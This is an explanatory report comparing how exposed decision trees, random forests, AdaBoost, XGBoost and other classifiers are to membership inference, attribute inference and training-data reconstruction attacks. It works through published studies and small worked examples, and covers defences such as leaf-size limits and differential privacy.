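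- AdaBoost, naive Bayes and a linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) kept the software's default settings. Logistic regression used a standard solver called Liblinear.

| Classifier | Churn | Contraceptive | Optdigits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.48 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Random forest | 1.37 | 1.59 | 1.03 |
| XGBoost | 2.11 | 1.82 | 1.03 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 1.56 | 1.46 | 1.01 |
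| Deep neural network | 2.43 | 1.40 | 1.05 |
| Linear classifier (SGD) | 1.04 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AdaBoost | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Logistic regression | 0.93 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Shallow neural network | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

Sadhukhan and Chakraborty call the first five classifiers vulnerable and the last five not vulnerable. On Churn and Contraceptive the two groups are clearly separated, with no ratios between 1.05 and 1.37. On Optdigits the distinction nearly disappears, and only the decision tree has a noticeably higher ratio. On Body, k-nearest neighbours had the highest ratio, 1.30, ahead of the decision tree, random forest and XGBoost at 1.16 to 1.17, while the deep network was at 1.03. The split therefore describes which classifiers can have a large ratio, but a "vulnerable" classifier may have hardly any gap on a given dataset.

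The experiments also found no strong link between a classifier's vulnerability and how easily people can understand its decisions. Decision trees and naive Bayes are both easy to interpret, but they were in opposite vulnerability groups.

Small differences between these ratios are not meaningful. Logistic regression has a ratio of 0.93 on Churn, so it did better on the test records than on its training records, most likely by chance. This suggests that ratios between about 0.93 and 1.07 cannot be told apart on that dataset.

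The ratios are also hard to compare with attack accuracies such as those of Truex and colleagues. Where the performance measure is accuracy, though, the gap attack gives a partial translation. Its accuracy is ½ plus half the generalisation gap. Training accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a classifier with vulnerability ratio v has a generalisation gap of at most 1 − 1/v. The gap attack is therefore right in at most this share of cases:

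1 − 1/(2v)

On Contraceptive, this gives at most 73% for XGBoost, 69% for the decision tree, 66% for k-nearest neighbours and 51% for logistic regression. On Optdigits, the decision tree's ratio of 1.12 gives at most 55%. The conversion does not work for Churn, where the score is average precision, which depends on how the classifier ranks all the records and not on how many it gets right. The highest ratio in the table, 2.43 for the deep network on Churn, is mostly due to the network ranking new customers badly. Its average precision on test records was at most 0.41.

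### When the ratio and the attack disagree

Testing the ratio requires accuracies and attack results for the same classifiers. *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports both for logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs). A linear SVM resembles logistic regression, but it is trained to find the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin.

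Most of the comparison used shopping records like those of Truex and colleagues, with 599 yes-or-no features. The classifiers were trained on 16,000 of 20,000 sampled customers. The forests had 100 trees without a depth limit, and the neural network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons. The attack scores each record by the target classifier's highest class probability, so it does not need the true label. In the version with 100 classes, all four classifiers correctly classified at least 99.9% of their training records. The ratios in the table follow from the training and test accuracies.

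| Classifier | Test accuracy, 100 classes | Vulnerability ratio, 100 classes | Attack AUC, 100 classes | Attack AUC, 10 classes | Attack AUC, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 48.4% | 2.07 | 0.765 | 0.521 | 0.499 |
| Random forest | 60.6% | 1.65 | 0.998 | 0.902 | 0.781 |
| Neural network | 76.5% | 1.31 | 0.708 | 0.558 | 0.521 |
| SVM | 79.9% | 1.25 | 0.855 | 0.530 | 0.502 |

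With 100 classes, logistic regression has the highest ratio, which would make it the most exposed, and the SVM has the lowest. But the attack finds almost every member of the forest's training data and does second best against the SVM, so a developer who chose the SVM for its low ratio would get a model that leaks more to this attack than logistic regression does. With two classes, the attack can exploit only the forest out of the four classifiers.

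Part of the disagreement comes from the attack itself, which uses only the target's confidence. A classifier can be confident and wrong about a new record. Logistic regression got 52% of the new shoppers wrong, so the gap attack, which only checks whether the predicted label is correct, would have been right about 76% of the time. On Zhao and colleagues' neural network for photographs in 100 classes, the confidence attack had an AUC of 0.524, almost no better than guessing, while an attack that used the loss had 0.844. The figures for logistic regression, the SVM and the neural network are therefore minimum values. The forest's AUC of 0.998 is close to the maximum, so it would stay at the top under any better attack.

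On a second dataset, of places that users of the social network Foursquare had visited, the forest was the most exposed (0.975), followed by the SVM (0.916), logistic regression (0.897) and the neural network (0.705). The order was the same on the shopping records with 100 classes.

Zhao and colleagues compared classifier families as a side result. They mainly wanted to know whether an attacker who has most of a person's record can use a membership attack to fill in the missing fields. Their attacker is missing 15 yes-or-no features, tries all 32,768 ways of filling them in, and picks the version that looks most like a member. Against neural networks, this almost never recovered the exact record. The attacker's advantage, which is the success rate on members minus the success rate on non-members, stayed below one percentage point on every dataset.

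The membership attacks could not distinguish a training record from a near-copy that differed in only a few features. Zhao and colleagues checked whether this also holds for logistic regression, SVMs and random forests, though they ran the full attribute attack only on neural networks. The random forest was easier to attack than the others when non-members were fairly close to members. Even against the forest, the attack's AUC was about 0.5 for non-members that differed from a training record in a single feature.

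This fits with the noise experiment of Truex and colleagues. If the analyst has one of Ms Novak's details wrong, the classifier may still respond as if the record were in its training data. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the classifier's outputs which version of the record is correct.

### Weaker and narrower comparisons

Alsubhi, Gharawi and Alahmadi (2022) also found random forests to be the most exposed classifier in *A Performance Study of Membership Inference Attacks on Different Machine Learning*. They compared forests, k-nearest neighbours, SVMs and logistic regression on Adult and on two small datasets, one of 569 breast tumours and one of 1,797 handwritten digits. Like Zhao and colleagues, they guessed that a record was a member if the target's highest class probability was above a threshold. They report an average attack accuracy of more than 95% for forests and about 78%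 for k-nearest neighbours and SVMs, which they describe as the most immune.

The 78% may not show any exposure. On Adult, with 80% of the data, the attack on the SVM had a precision of 75.0%, found 100% of the members and was right 74.8% of the time. If three quarters of the tested records were members, calling every record a member would give nearly the same figures. Many of the rows for k-nearest neighbours and some for logistic regression have this pattern. The results for k-nearest neighbours and the random forest on 80% of the tumour data are also identical in every column, which is probably a copying error.

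The forest's accuracy as a classifier on Adult was 99.97% using all of the data but 88.57% using 80% of it. The jump more likely came from testing the forest on its own training records than from better learning. It is still credible that in most of the tests the attack did much better against forests than against k-nearest neighbours on the same data. The study adds little about the order of the other three classifiers.

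Unlike LiRA, none of these attacks sets a separate standard for each record. Preen and Smith (2026) ran the closest LiRA comparison in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*. They attacked decision trees, random forests and XGBoost on tables with two classes, but not the other families.

In newer work on tabular data, Pêra and colleagues found less alarming results than Truex and colleagues did. Several kinds of attack performed poorly overall, doing only slightly better than guessing even against overfitted models. But attacks with a low average success could still expose a large share of the people whose combination of features was unique. Average attack accuracy does not show this, which is a good reason to be careful with the rows near 50% in the results of Truex and colleagues.

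Pooling the published experiments does not produce a reliable ranking of classifiers either, because researchers have attacked some types far more often than others. The 42 papers with comparable figures report about 400 attack accuracies for neural networks and 72 for decision trees, but only 11 for regression models, seven for naive Bayes and five for k-nearest neighbours. All the results for naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours come from a single study.

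Even when a statistical adjustment finds a difference between classifiers, the estimate can be very imprecise. On sparse data, which has few records for its number of features and classes, attacks on regression models were an estimated 18.5 percentage points more accurate than attacks on neural networks. That estimate is based on three results for regression, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 35 points. Attacks on decision trees were an estimated 15.5 points more accurate than attacks on neural networks, with an interval from about 5 to 25.

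### Where the studies agree and clash

In all four comparisons that report results for each classifier family, trees or forests were among the more exposed classifiers. This held for single trees under a shadow-model attack and for forests under a simple confidence attack. It also held when Sadhukhan and Chakraborty limited tree depth to 10, so unlimited growth cannot be the whole explanation. The size of the effect varies widely, from a ratio of 1.03 for the forest on Optdigits to almost perfect attacks on the forests of Zhao and colleagues.

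The evidence that naive Bayes leaks little comes from fewer experiments, but it is consistent. Truex and colleagues found at most 57.6% attack accuracy, and Sadhukhan and Chakraborty found ratios between 0.97 and 1.05 on all five datasets. In *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy*, Long, Bindschaedler and Gunter (2017) also proved that naive Bayes training is stable, meaning that a change to the training records has little effect on the resulting classifier. They showed that k-nearest neighbours does not have this property. They proved that random decision trees do, because their tests do not depend on the training data, but this result does not carry over to ordinary decision trees, which use the training records to choose their tests.

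The studies disagree most clearly about logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours. Truex and colleagues found logistic regression far more exposed than k-nearest neighbours on all four Purchases datasets, by 28 percentage points on Purchases-100. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty found that k-nearest neighbours was vulnerable and logistic regression was not.

The two studies disagree mostly about logistic regression, which showed almost no exposure in one and almost as much as a decision tree in the other. K-nearest neighbours, with five neighbours in both studies, is in the middle each time. Against it, Truex and colleagues' attack was right 51% to 68% of the time, and the ratio on Contraceptive means the gap attack could be right at most 66% of the time.

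The studies differ in their numbers of features and classes, which could explain this. Logistic regression has roughly one weight for every combination of feature and class. Contraceptive has nine features and three classes, so the model has about 30 weights for more than a thousand training records. The shopping data of Zhao and colleagues has 599 features and 100 classes, so the model has about 60,000 weights for 16,000 records, which leaves plenty of room to fit individual shoppers. As they reduced the number of classes from 100 to two, the attack's AUC against logistic regression fell from 0.765 to 0.499. Truex and colleagues also found almost no exposure for logistic regression on Adult, which has 14 features and two classes. The two main comparisons agree about logistic regression on tables of that shape.

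Zhao and colleagues also set the penalty on large weights to a hundredth of the software's default, which makes overfitting easier. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty don't report changing the penalty.

Results for k-nearest neighbours on small tables still disagree. On Adult, the attack of Truex and colleagues was right only 51.2% of the time. On Churn, another two-class table of personal details, Sadhukhan and Chakraborty measured a ratio of 1.56. The measures differ, since average precision on a rare class can change a lot when the classifier ranks a few customers who left correctly only because it has stored their records. Accuracy over all the customers would hardly change. An attacker who targets customers who left might therefore learn much more from the classifier than one who picks customers at random, but neither study tested such an attacker.

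The ranking of neural networks is the least settled. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty's shallow and deep networks had ratios of 1.02 and 2.43 on the same insurance customers, so knowing that a classifier is a neural network reveals little about its exposure without knowing its size. Under the confidence attack, Zhao and colleagues' network had the lowest AUC of their four classifiers on the shopping records with 100 classes. A shadow-model attack on a similar network reached 0.842, though Zhao and colleagues trained that network on a different share of the data.

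## Why do decision trees remember single records, and do random forests hide them?

Trees and forests revealed so much about their training data in these comparisons because a tree keeps splitting its training records until each group contains a single class, unless something stops it earlier. A customer who doesn't fit the general pattern therefore ends up with a rule that applies only to her.

### Growing a tree on eight customers

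Suppose an insurer trains a churn classifier on eight invented records, one of which belongs to Ms Novak.

| Customer | Age | Years with the insurer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1 | cancelled |
| B | 31 | 2 | cancelled |
| C | 44 | 3 | cancelled |
| D | 39 | 6 | stayed |
| E | 47 | 8 | stayed |
| F | 70 | 9 | stayed |
| Ms Novak | 58 | 10 | cancelled |
| G | 58 | 12 | stayed |

New customers leave and long-standing ones stay, except for Ms Novak. Many programs choose a test using the Gini impurity of a group, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. It is 0 when a group has only one class and 0.5 when two classes are evenly split, as they are at the start of this tree.

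1. The best first test is whether a customer has been with the insurer for more than 4.5 years. A, B and C form a pure group. The other five include one who cancelled, so their impurity is 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32. Averaged over all eight customers, this is 0.20. The best test on age only reaches 0.33.
2. Among the remaining five, the best test is whether the customer has been there for more than 9.5 years. D, E and F form a pure group of customers who stayed.
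3. Ms Novak and G are left. They are the same age, so only their years with the insurer separate them. A test at 11 years gives each of them a leaf.

The finished tree gives each of the eight customers' true labels a probability of 1. This happens with any fully grown tree, unless two training records have identical features but different labels.

If the tree is trained again without Ms Novak's record, the first test produces two pure groups and training stops, so the new tree gives her a 0 probability of cancelling. A single query about a customer aged 58 with ten years' history shows which of the two trees the insurer is using.

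Customer A is much safer. Without A, the tree has the same first test and makes the same predictions, so an outsider's queries reveal nothing about whether A was in the training data. Without G, however, training doesn't add the third test, and the tree predicts that anyone with more than 9.5 years' history will cancel. G is a typical customer but is exposed because the closest training record is an exception.

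Real attackers don't know the other seven records. They also can't rely on the probability alone, because a fully grown tree returns 0 or 1 for people outside the training data as well. A wrong prediction shows that the record was not in the training data (again leaving aside records with identical features). A correct prediction is strong evidence of membership only for someone like Ms Novak, whom most other trees would misclassify.

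### Depth and leaf size

The developer can stop the tree before it isolates anyone. With a maximum depth of two, Ms Novak and G share a leaf, and the tree gives her a 50% probability of cancelling. With a maximum depth of one, she shares a leaf with four customers who stayed. Her probability falls to 20%, so the tree wrongly predicts that she will stay, even though it was trained on her record.

A minimum leaf size works more directly. Suppose Ms Novak is in a leaf with m records, and c of the others have the same label as she does. The leaf gives that label a probability of (c + 1)/m with her record and c/(m − 1) without it. The difference is

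(m − 1 − c) / (m(m − 1))

which is largest when nobody else in the leaf shares her label, and is then 1/m. If every leaf has at least 20 records, one person can therefore change a leaf's probability by at most five percentage points. This assumes that the tests stay the same. A record can also change which tests the training procedure chooses, and then the effect on a prediction can be larger.

A depth limit is looser, because a tree of depth d can have up to 2^d leaves. The trees of Sadhukhan and Chakraborty had a maximum depth of 10, which allows 1,024 leaves. Their Contraceptive training set had only about 1,180 records, so the tree could have almost one leaf per record. This probably explains much of the tree's high vulnerability ratio of 1.63 on that dataset. A large study of tree settings by Preen and Smith also found that deep trees and small leaves were among the main risk factors.

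A leaf that contains one person is like a table cell with a count of one. Statistical offices have long avoided publishing such cells, and Preen and Smith point out that a tree divides people into groups exactly as a table does. They apply two of the offices' rules to trees. The first sets a minimum count for each cell, which Ms Novak's leaf breaks. The second forbids cells that reveal something about everyone in a group. The leaf with D, E and F breaks this rule because all three people stayed, so anyone who knows that E is in the data and has been a customer for eight years learns that E stayed. A fully grown tree consists almost entirely of leaves whose members all had the same outcome.

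Hiding a decision tree's small counts isn't enough if the larger ones remain, because a reader can work out the small ones by subtraction. Scikit-learn stores counts at every test as well as every leaf. If five customers reach the second test and three go one way, two must have gone the other way. Statistical tables have the same problem, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes how statisticians choose which cells to suppress so that nobody can work them out from the row and column totals.

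### Guessing a hidden answer from the counts

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) showed how an attacker can use the number of training records that followed each path through a decision tree. The attacks targeted trees on BigML, a service where users could publish trained models. Publishers could allow only queries, or let others download the tree with these counts.

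The attacker knows most of a person's survey answers and wants the missing one. One version of the attack uses counts of how many training records followed each path through the tree. The attacker finds the paths that fit the known answers if the missing answer is "yes", and those that fit if it is "no". He then picks the more likely answer based on the counts for those paths and how common each answer was overall. If 12 training records took the only path that fits "yes" and one took the path for "no", the counts favour "yes". Without the counts, he can only query the tree with each possible answer and see which one gives the prediction that best fits the person's known label.

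One tree came from a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether people had ever cheated on their partner. The attack used the 332 people who answered both questions. The other tree came from a survey on marital happiness, with 16,127 usable records, and the hidden answer was whether someone had watched an X-rated film in the past year. All figures in the table are percentages, and precision and recall refer to the "yes" answers.

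| Attacker | Infidelity: accuracy | Infidelity: precision | Infidelity: recall | Films: accuracy | Films: precision | Films: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the tree and its counts | 86.4 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 80.3 | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Can only send queries | 85.8 | 85.7 | 21.1 | 80.0 | 38.8 | 1.0 |
| Always guesses "no" | 82.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An attacker who had the counts never wrongly inferred a "yes", but found few of the people who had given that answer. They identified about 12 of the roughly 57 in the first survey, a recall of 21.1%, and about 20 of roughly 2,900 in the second. The attack on the film question was less accurate overall than always guessing "no".

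Fredrikson and colleagues also trained 100 trees on random halves of each dataset and ran the attack on both the training half and the held-out half. Precision was up to 70 percentage points higher for people in the training half, and recall up to 20 points higher. The trees therefore revealed something about their training records beyond the general patterns in the population.

The attack's accuracy also depended on where the sensitive question appeared in the tree. When the question was forced to the top, the attack was only about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing "no", and the tree classified steak preferences best. The attack worked better when the question appeared in the middle of the tree, where the training procedure used it in many more splits.

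### How much of this is ordinary guesswork?

For decades, statisticians have filled in missing survey answers based on how people with similar answers responded, a method called imputation. Imputation needs no access to a model, so an attack that guesses a hidden field is evidence that the model reveals its training data only if the attack guesses better than imputation does, or better for records in the training data than for other records.

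Some well-known attacks fail this test. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) discusses Abowd's reconstruction of the 2010 US census, which showed no vulnerability when compared with assigning people the majority race or ethnicity. Abowd had concluded from the attack's success at inferring race and ethnicity that the published data was highly vulnerable.

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation with attacks that query a classifier. They hid people's gender and race in census data, and gender and ethnicity in Texas hospital data. Imputation without the classifier was right 59% to 82% of the time, depending on the field. The best attack that queried the classifier also used imputation, and it was one to five percentage points more accurate. They also tested an attack from *Are Your Sensitive Attributes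 Private?* (2022), whose targets included decision trees. In three of the four cases, it did worse than always guessing the most common value.

Access to the classifier helped more when the attacker knew little about the population. Jayaraman and Evans had each method pick the 100 patients it ranked as most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 records to learn from, imputation was right for 62% of its picks, and an attack that inspected the neurons inside the classifier was right for 64%. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24% and the attack to 50%. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) similarly found that attacks on the classifier beat imputation in three of the five most vulnerable groups when the attacker's own data came from a population that had drifted away from the target group.

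Even these successes don't clearly show that the classifier retained traces of individual training records. Jayaraman and Evans report that the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training data, so the classifier was revealing facts about the population. That can still harm people, but removing one person's record wouldn't protect them. The BigML trees are different because the attack worked much better on their training records than on other records. Jayaraman and Evans tested attacks with inside access only on neural networks, so their results don't contradict those for trees that publish counts.

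### What averaging does to the trace

A random forest trains each tree on a bootstrap sample. From N training records, the software draws N times at random and puts each record back after drawing it, so some records appear several times and others not at all. The chance that one draw misses Ms Novak is 1 − 1/N. The chance that all N draws miss her is

(1 − 1/N)^N

If each tree in a random forest trains on N records drawn with replacement from a training set of N, the chance that a tree's sample omits a given record is (1 − 1/N)^N. This is 36.6% for 100 records and approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, as N grows, so a given record is in about 63.2% of the samples.

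Suppose the trees are fully grown, and that trees which did not train on her record vote for her true label half the time. The trees that did train on it always vote for the true label. If she is a member, the forest's probability for her label is about

0.632 · 1 + 0.368 · 0.5 = 0.82

If she is not a member, it is 0.50. Averaging reduces the effect of her record but does not remove it. In general, if trees trained without her record are right with probability q, the two cases differ by 0.632 · (1 − q).

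Some developers switch the bootstrap off and rely on random choices of features to make the trees differ. Every tree is then trained on every member, so members get a probability of 1.

| Chance that a tree without the record is right (q) | Non-member | Member, with bootstrap | Member, without bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (typical customer) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
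| 0.10 (unusual customer) | 0.10 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Drawing fewer records for each tree weakens the trace further. With N/2 draws, a record appears in about 39% of the samples, and the 0.82 in the example falls to 0.70.

Averaging can also make a forest more exposed than one of its trees to an attacker who sees probabilities, even though the forest's average gap is smaller. A single fully grown tree returns 0 or 1. In the example with q = 0.5, a non-member gets a 1 half the time, so the gap attack would be right in 75% of cases. In a forest of 100 trees, the non-member's probability will usually be within about 0.05 of 0.50, and the member's within about 0.04 of 0.82. An attacker who guesses "member" only when the probability is above two thirds would then almost always be right. This fits the almost perfect attack on the forests of Zhao and colleagues.

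In practice, q varies from person to person. A non-member whom most trees get right may well receive 0.90, more than a member with a q of 0.5 gets. The attacker can correct for this by training shadow forests to estimate each person's q, as in LiRA.

### Rebuilding the training data from a published forest

An attacker who has the forest itself can try to recover the whole training table. Each tree is a set of counts over the same people, so the attacker looks for a table that matches the counts in every tree.

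Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, illustrate this with two small trees grown on the same four records. The first tree shows that both records of the first class have the value 0 for features 2 and 3. The second shows that one record of the second class has the value 0 for feature 2 and the other has 1. The trees don't show which records in one correspond to which in the other, and with a hundred trees nobody could match them by hand.

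Ferry and colleagues therefore gave the problem to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. The unknowns are each record's features and label, the leaf it reaches in each tree, and the number of times it appears in each bootstrap sample. The conditions are that every leaf has the right count for each class and that every record passes the tests on the way to its leaf. Many datasets may meet these conditions, so the solver looks for the one whose bootstrap counts are most likely. They proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but the solver still handled many of the cases they tried.

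The forests were trained on three datasets with yes-or-no features. COMPAS covers criminal offenders in Florida and whether they reoffended, Adult is the income data used in the earlier comparisons, and Default Credit covers credit card customers in Taiwan. Each main experiment trained on 100 random records. The attacker knew the number of records and the possible values of each feature.

Without the bootstrap, the attack recovered every feature of every record from the deepest forests on all three datasets. With 100 trees and no depth limit, it took about 100 to 200 seconds on average. With the bootstrap, which scikit-learn uses by default, the attack recovered around 90% to 95% of the data, and adding more trees didn't make the recovery complete. On Default Credit, the solver found no solution within five hours in four of the five runs with 100 fully grown trees.

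The 90% to 95% is less impressive than it looks, because even random guesses get 74% to 79% of the values right under the same scoring, which pairs each reconstructed record with a real one so that the two tables agree as closely as possible. Guesses based on how common each feature is in the population would presumably do better than random ones, but the experiments don't test them. The result without the bootstrap is much stronger, because guessing can't explain perfect recovery.

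The bootstrap helps hide records because the attacker doesn't know how often each record counts towards each tree. When Ferry and colleagues gave the solver a very good estimate of these counts, the error came close to zero again. Knowing some features of every record also made it easier to recover the remaining features, but knowing some complete records hardly helped to recover the other records.

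They also tried larger training sets without the bootstrap. On COMPAS, the attack recovered all 1,500 records in about two hours. It worked with up to 750 records on Adult and 500 on Default Credit, beyond which the models became too large for the software. The attack time grew roughly with the square of the number of records, but the exact rate varied between datasets. Extending the three trends to about 27,000 records, the size of the insurance training set, gives estimates from under two weeks to almost three years.

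The forest trained on 1,500 COMPAS records had a training accuracy of 70.4% and a test accuracy of 65.0%, a vulnerability ratio of 1.08. The gap attack would be right less than 53% of the time, yet the attacker recovered the entire table. Ferry and colleagues found no link between a forest's generalisation error and the success of the reconstruction, so a developer can't use the ratio to judge this risk before publishing a forest.

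The recovered table has no names, so the attacker still has to recognise people by details he already knows. He also needs the forest, including its training counts. Queries alone can be enough to copy a single tree, as *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) showed. Copying a forest is harder because each answer combines many trees, and *TrEEStealer* (2026) notes that people commonly see ensembles as a protection for this reason. Its attack observes which branches the program takes as it runs and recovers the tests in each tree, but not the training counts that the reconstruction uses. For an insurer that only answers queries, membership inference is the more immediate threat. Publishing several models trained on the same data makes reconstruction easier, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*.

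### Does differential privacy stop the reconstruction?

Under the formal definition of differential privacy, a randomised training procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and for any set U of possible results,

P(K(D₁) ∈ U) ≤ e^ε · P(K(D₂) ∈ U)

If ε is 0.1, adding Ms Novak's record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 5, the limit is about 148 times, which is a weak guarantee.

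The developer of a forest can choose all its tests at random, without looking at the data, and then add random noise to the leaf counts. A test based on the data, such as "between 9.5 and 11 years", would itself point to Ms Novak. The noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If every tree uses all the records, ε must be divided among the trees. With ten trees and an ε of 5, each tree has an ε of 0.5, and the noise on each count has an average size of 1/0.5 = 2. This is enough to hide a count of 1 but hardly changes a count of 50.

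*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to such forests. The solver now infers the true counts as well as the records, and it favors solutions in which the noise is likely. The forests again had 100 training records from the same three datasets, but this time every tree used all 100 records. The table shows the share of feature values that the attack got wrong for forests of ten trees of depth 5.

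| ε | Adult | COMPAS | Default Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11% | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% | 18% |
| 1 | 19% | 16% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 29% | 32% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 21% | 26% |

Stronger privacy steadily increased the attack's error. At an ε of 0.1, the attack did worse than random guessing, but the forests were often no more accurate than always predicting the most common class. Gorgé and colleagues conclude that only useless forests resisted the attack completely, but mention a few exceptions, mostly among single trees and forests of 30 trees. Adding trees helped the attacker only up to a point. On COMPAS with an ε of 1, the error fell from 19% with one tree to 15% with five, then rose to 28% with 20 because each tree's share of ε shrank and the noise grew.

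The small training sets may make the trade-off between privacy and accuracy look harsher than it is. A tree of depth 5 has up to 32 leaves, so with 100 records each leaf holds about three. With ten trees and an ε of 1, the noise has an average size of 10, which is much larger than those counts. With 27,000 customers, a typical leaf would hold hundreds, and the same noise would barely change the predictions. Gorgé and colleagues did not test forests trained on that many records.

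A reconstruction can beat random guessing even when differential privacy holds. Differential privacy limits how much any one customer's record can affect the forest, but it allows the forest to reveal what customers are generally like. At an ε of 1, part of the attack's advantage could come from learning how common each feature is, which is imputation. To test how much individual records contribute, an experimenter could repeat the attack on forests trained without one particular person and check whether the reconstructed table contains that person's details less often.

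## Why does gradient boosting leak more than AdaBoost?

A random forest partly hides unusual people by averaging its trees. Boosting should expose them, because each new tree is trained to correct the earlier trees' errors, and those errors often involve unusual people. In Sadhukhan and Chakraborty's comparison, gradient boosting had a large footprint of its training data, but AdaBoost had almost none.

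| Dataset | XGBoost: vulnerability ratio | AdaBoost: vulnerability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | 2.11 | 0.97 |
| Contraceptive | 1.82 | 1.04 |
| Customer | 1.76 | 1.04 |
| Body | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| Optdigits | 1.03 | 1.02 |

On Customer, XGBoost had the highest ratio of all ten classifiers. The gap attack could be right at most 72% of the time against XGBoost and 52% against AdaBoost.

### AdaBoost on eight customers

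In scikit-learn, AdaBoost uses 50 trees by default, and each tree makes a single test. Take the eight customers from the previous section, where new customers cancel and long-standing ones stay, except for Ms Novak, who cancelled after ten years. The first three rounds go like this:

1. All eight records have a weight of 1/8. The best single test is whether a customer has been with the insurer for more than 4.5 years. It is wrong only about Ms Novak, so its weighted error is 1/8. The tree gets a vote of ln((1 − error)/error) = ln 7, or about 1.95.
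2. Because the first tree got Ms Novak wrong, AdaBoost multiplies her weight by 7 and rescales the weights to add up to 1. She now has half of the total weight, and the other seven have 1/14 each. The best test is now at 11 years (a test on age does equally well). The tree predicts that everyone except G will cancel, which is wrong for D, E and F. Its error is 3/14 and its vote is 1.30.
3. D, E and F gain weight, and the best test moves to 9.5 years. The tree predicts that only Ms Novak and G will cancel. Its vote is 1.50.

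To classify a customer, AdaBoost adds up the votes, counting "cancel" as positive and "stay" as negative. For Ms Novak the total is −1.95 + 1.30 + 1.50 = 0.85, so the classifier correctly predicts that she will cancel. It also classifies the other seven customers correctly. If AdaBoost is trained without her record, the first test separates the remaining customers perfectly, so training stops and the classifier predicts that she will stay. A single query is therefore enough to distinguish the two classifiers, as it was with a single tree.

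So AdaBoost can memorise a person too, if it has enough tests relative to the number of records. Here it had three tests for eight customers. In the insurance data it had only 50 tests for about 27,000 customers, so it could hardly single anyone out.

### Gradient boosting on the same customers

Gradient boosting keeps a running score for each record instead of a weight. As *SilentWood* (2024) describes, XGBoost adds up the values of the leaves that a record reaches and, when there are two classes, converts the sum into a probability p with an S-shaped curve. Let y be 1 for customers who cancelled and 0 for those who stayed. The remaining error on a record is y − p, and each new tree tries to predict these errors. In the basic version of the method, a leaf gets the value

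Σ(y − p) / Σ p(1 − p)

where both sums cover the training records in the leaf. The training procedure multiplies this value by the learning rate and adds it to the scores of those records.

Suppose that each tree can make up to three tests in a row, enough to give Ms Novak her own leaf, and that the learning rate is 0.3, XGBoost's default. Half of the eight customers cancelled, so her probability starts at 50% and her error at 0.5. Her leaf gets the value 0.5/0.25 = 2, her score rises by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and her probability becomes 65%. The second tree then fits her remaining error of 0.35. The table shows her probability of cancelling as trees are added, with and without her record in the training data.

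| Number of trees | Trained with her record | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 43% |
| 1 | 65% | 31% |
| 2 | 74% | 22% |
| 3 | 81% | 16% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

After one tree, the two classifiers already predict different labels for her. The later trees only widen the gap between their probabilities.

The real XGBoost limits the influence of small leaves. It adds a penalty, 1 by default, to the denominator of the formula, which shrinks their values. Sadhukhan and Chakraborty also set its minimum child weight to 1, so the sum of p(1 − p) over the customers in each leaf must be at least 1. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, a leaf in the churn classifier needs at least four customers, and Ms Novak is never alone in one.

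XGBoost can fit a person whose label differs from those of similar people, even if she shares a leaf with others in every tree. The model's error on her moves the value of each leaf she falls into toward her label. This also worsens the predictions for the people who share that leaf, but later trees group them differently and can correct the error. After enough trees, the sum of her leaf values can match her label, even though that prediction would be wrong for everyone who resembles her.

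XGBoost has much more room than AdaBoost to fit individual training records. A tree of depth 6 has up to 64 leaves, and XGBoost builds 100 trees by default. With three classes it builds 300, because it grows one tree per class in each round. On Contraceptive, that allows up to 19,200 leaf values for about 1,180 training records, while AdaBoost's 50 trees have 100 leaves in total.

### Is it the boosting or the depth?

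Sadhukhan and Chakraborty's comparison alone doesn't show why gradient boosting leaks more, because the two classifiers differ in algorithm, tree depth and number of trees. A better test is to give AdaBoost larger trees.

*Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) tested AdaBoost with trees of up to 256 leaves. With these trees, AdaBoost fitted its training data perfectly, including records whose labels were noise, while AdaBoost with one-test trees still made errors on its training data. The paper reports no membership inference attacks because it predates their use on classifiers, but a perfect fit to noisy data guarantees that such an attack can beat guessing. If even the best possible classifier would get 20% of new records wrong, a classifier that gets every training record right has a generalisation gap of at least 20 points, and the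 gap attack is right at least 60% of the time. AdaBoost's low ratios are therefore a result of its default trees, and they probably won't stay low if a developer makes the trees deeper.

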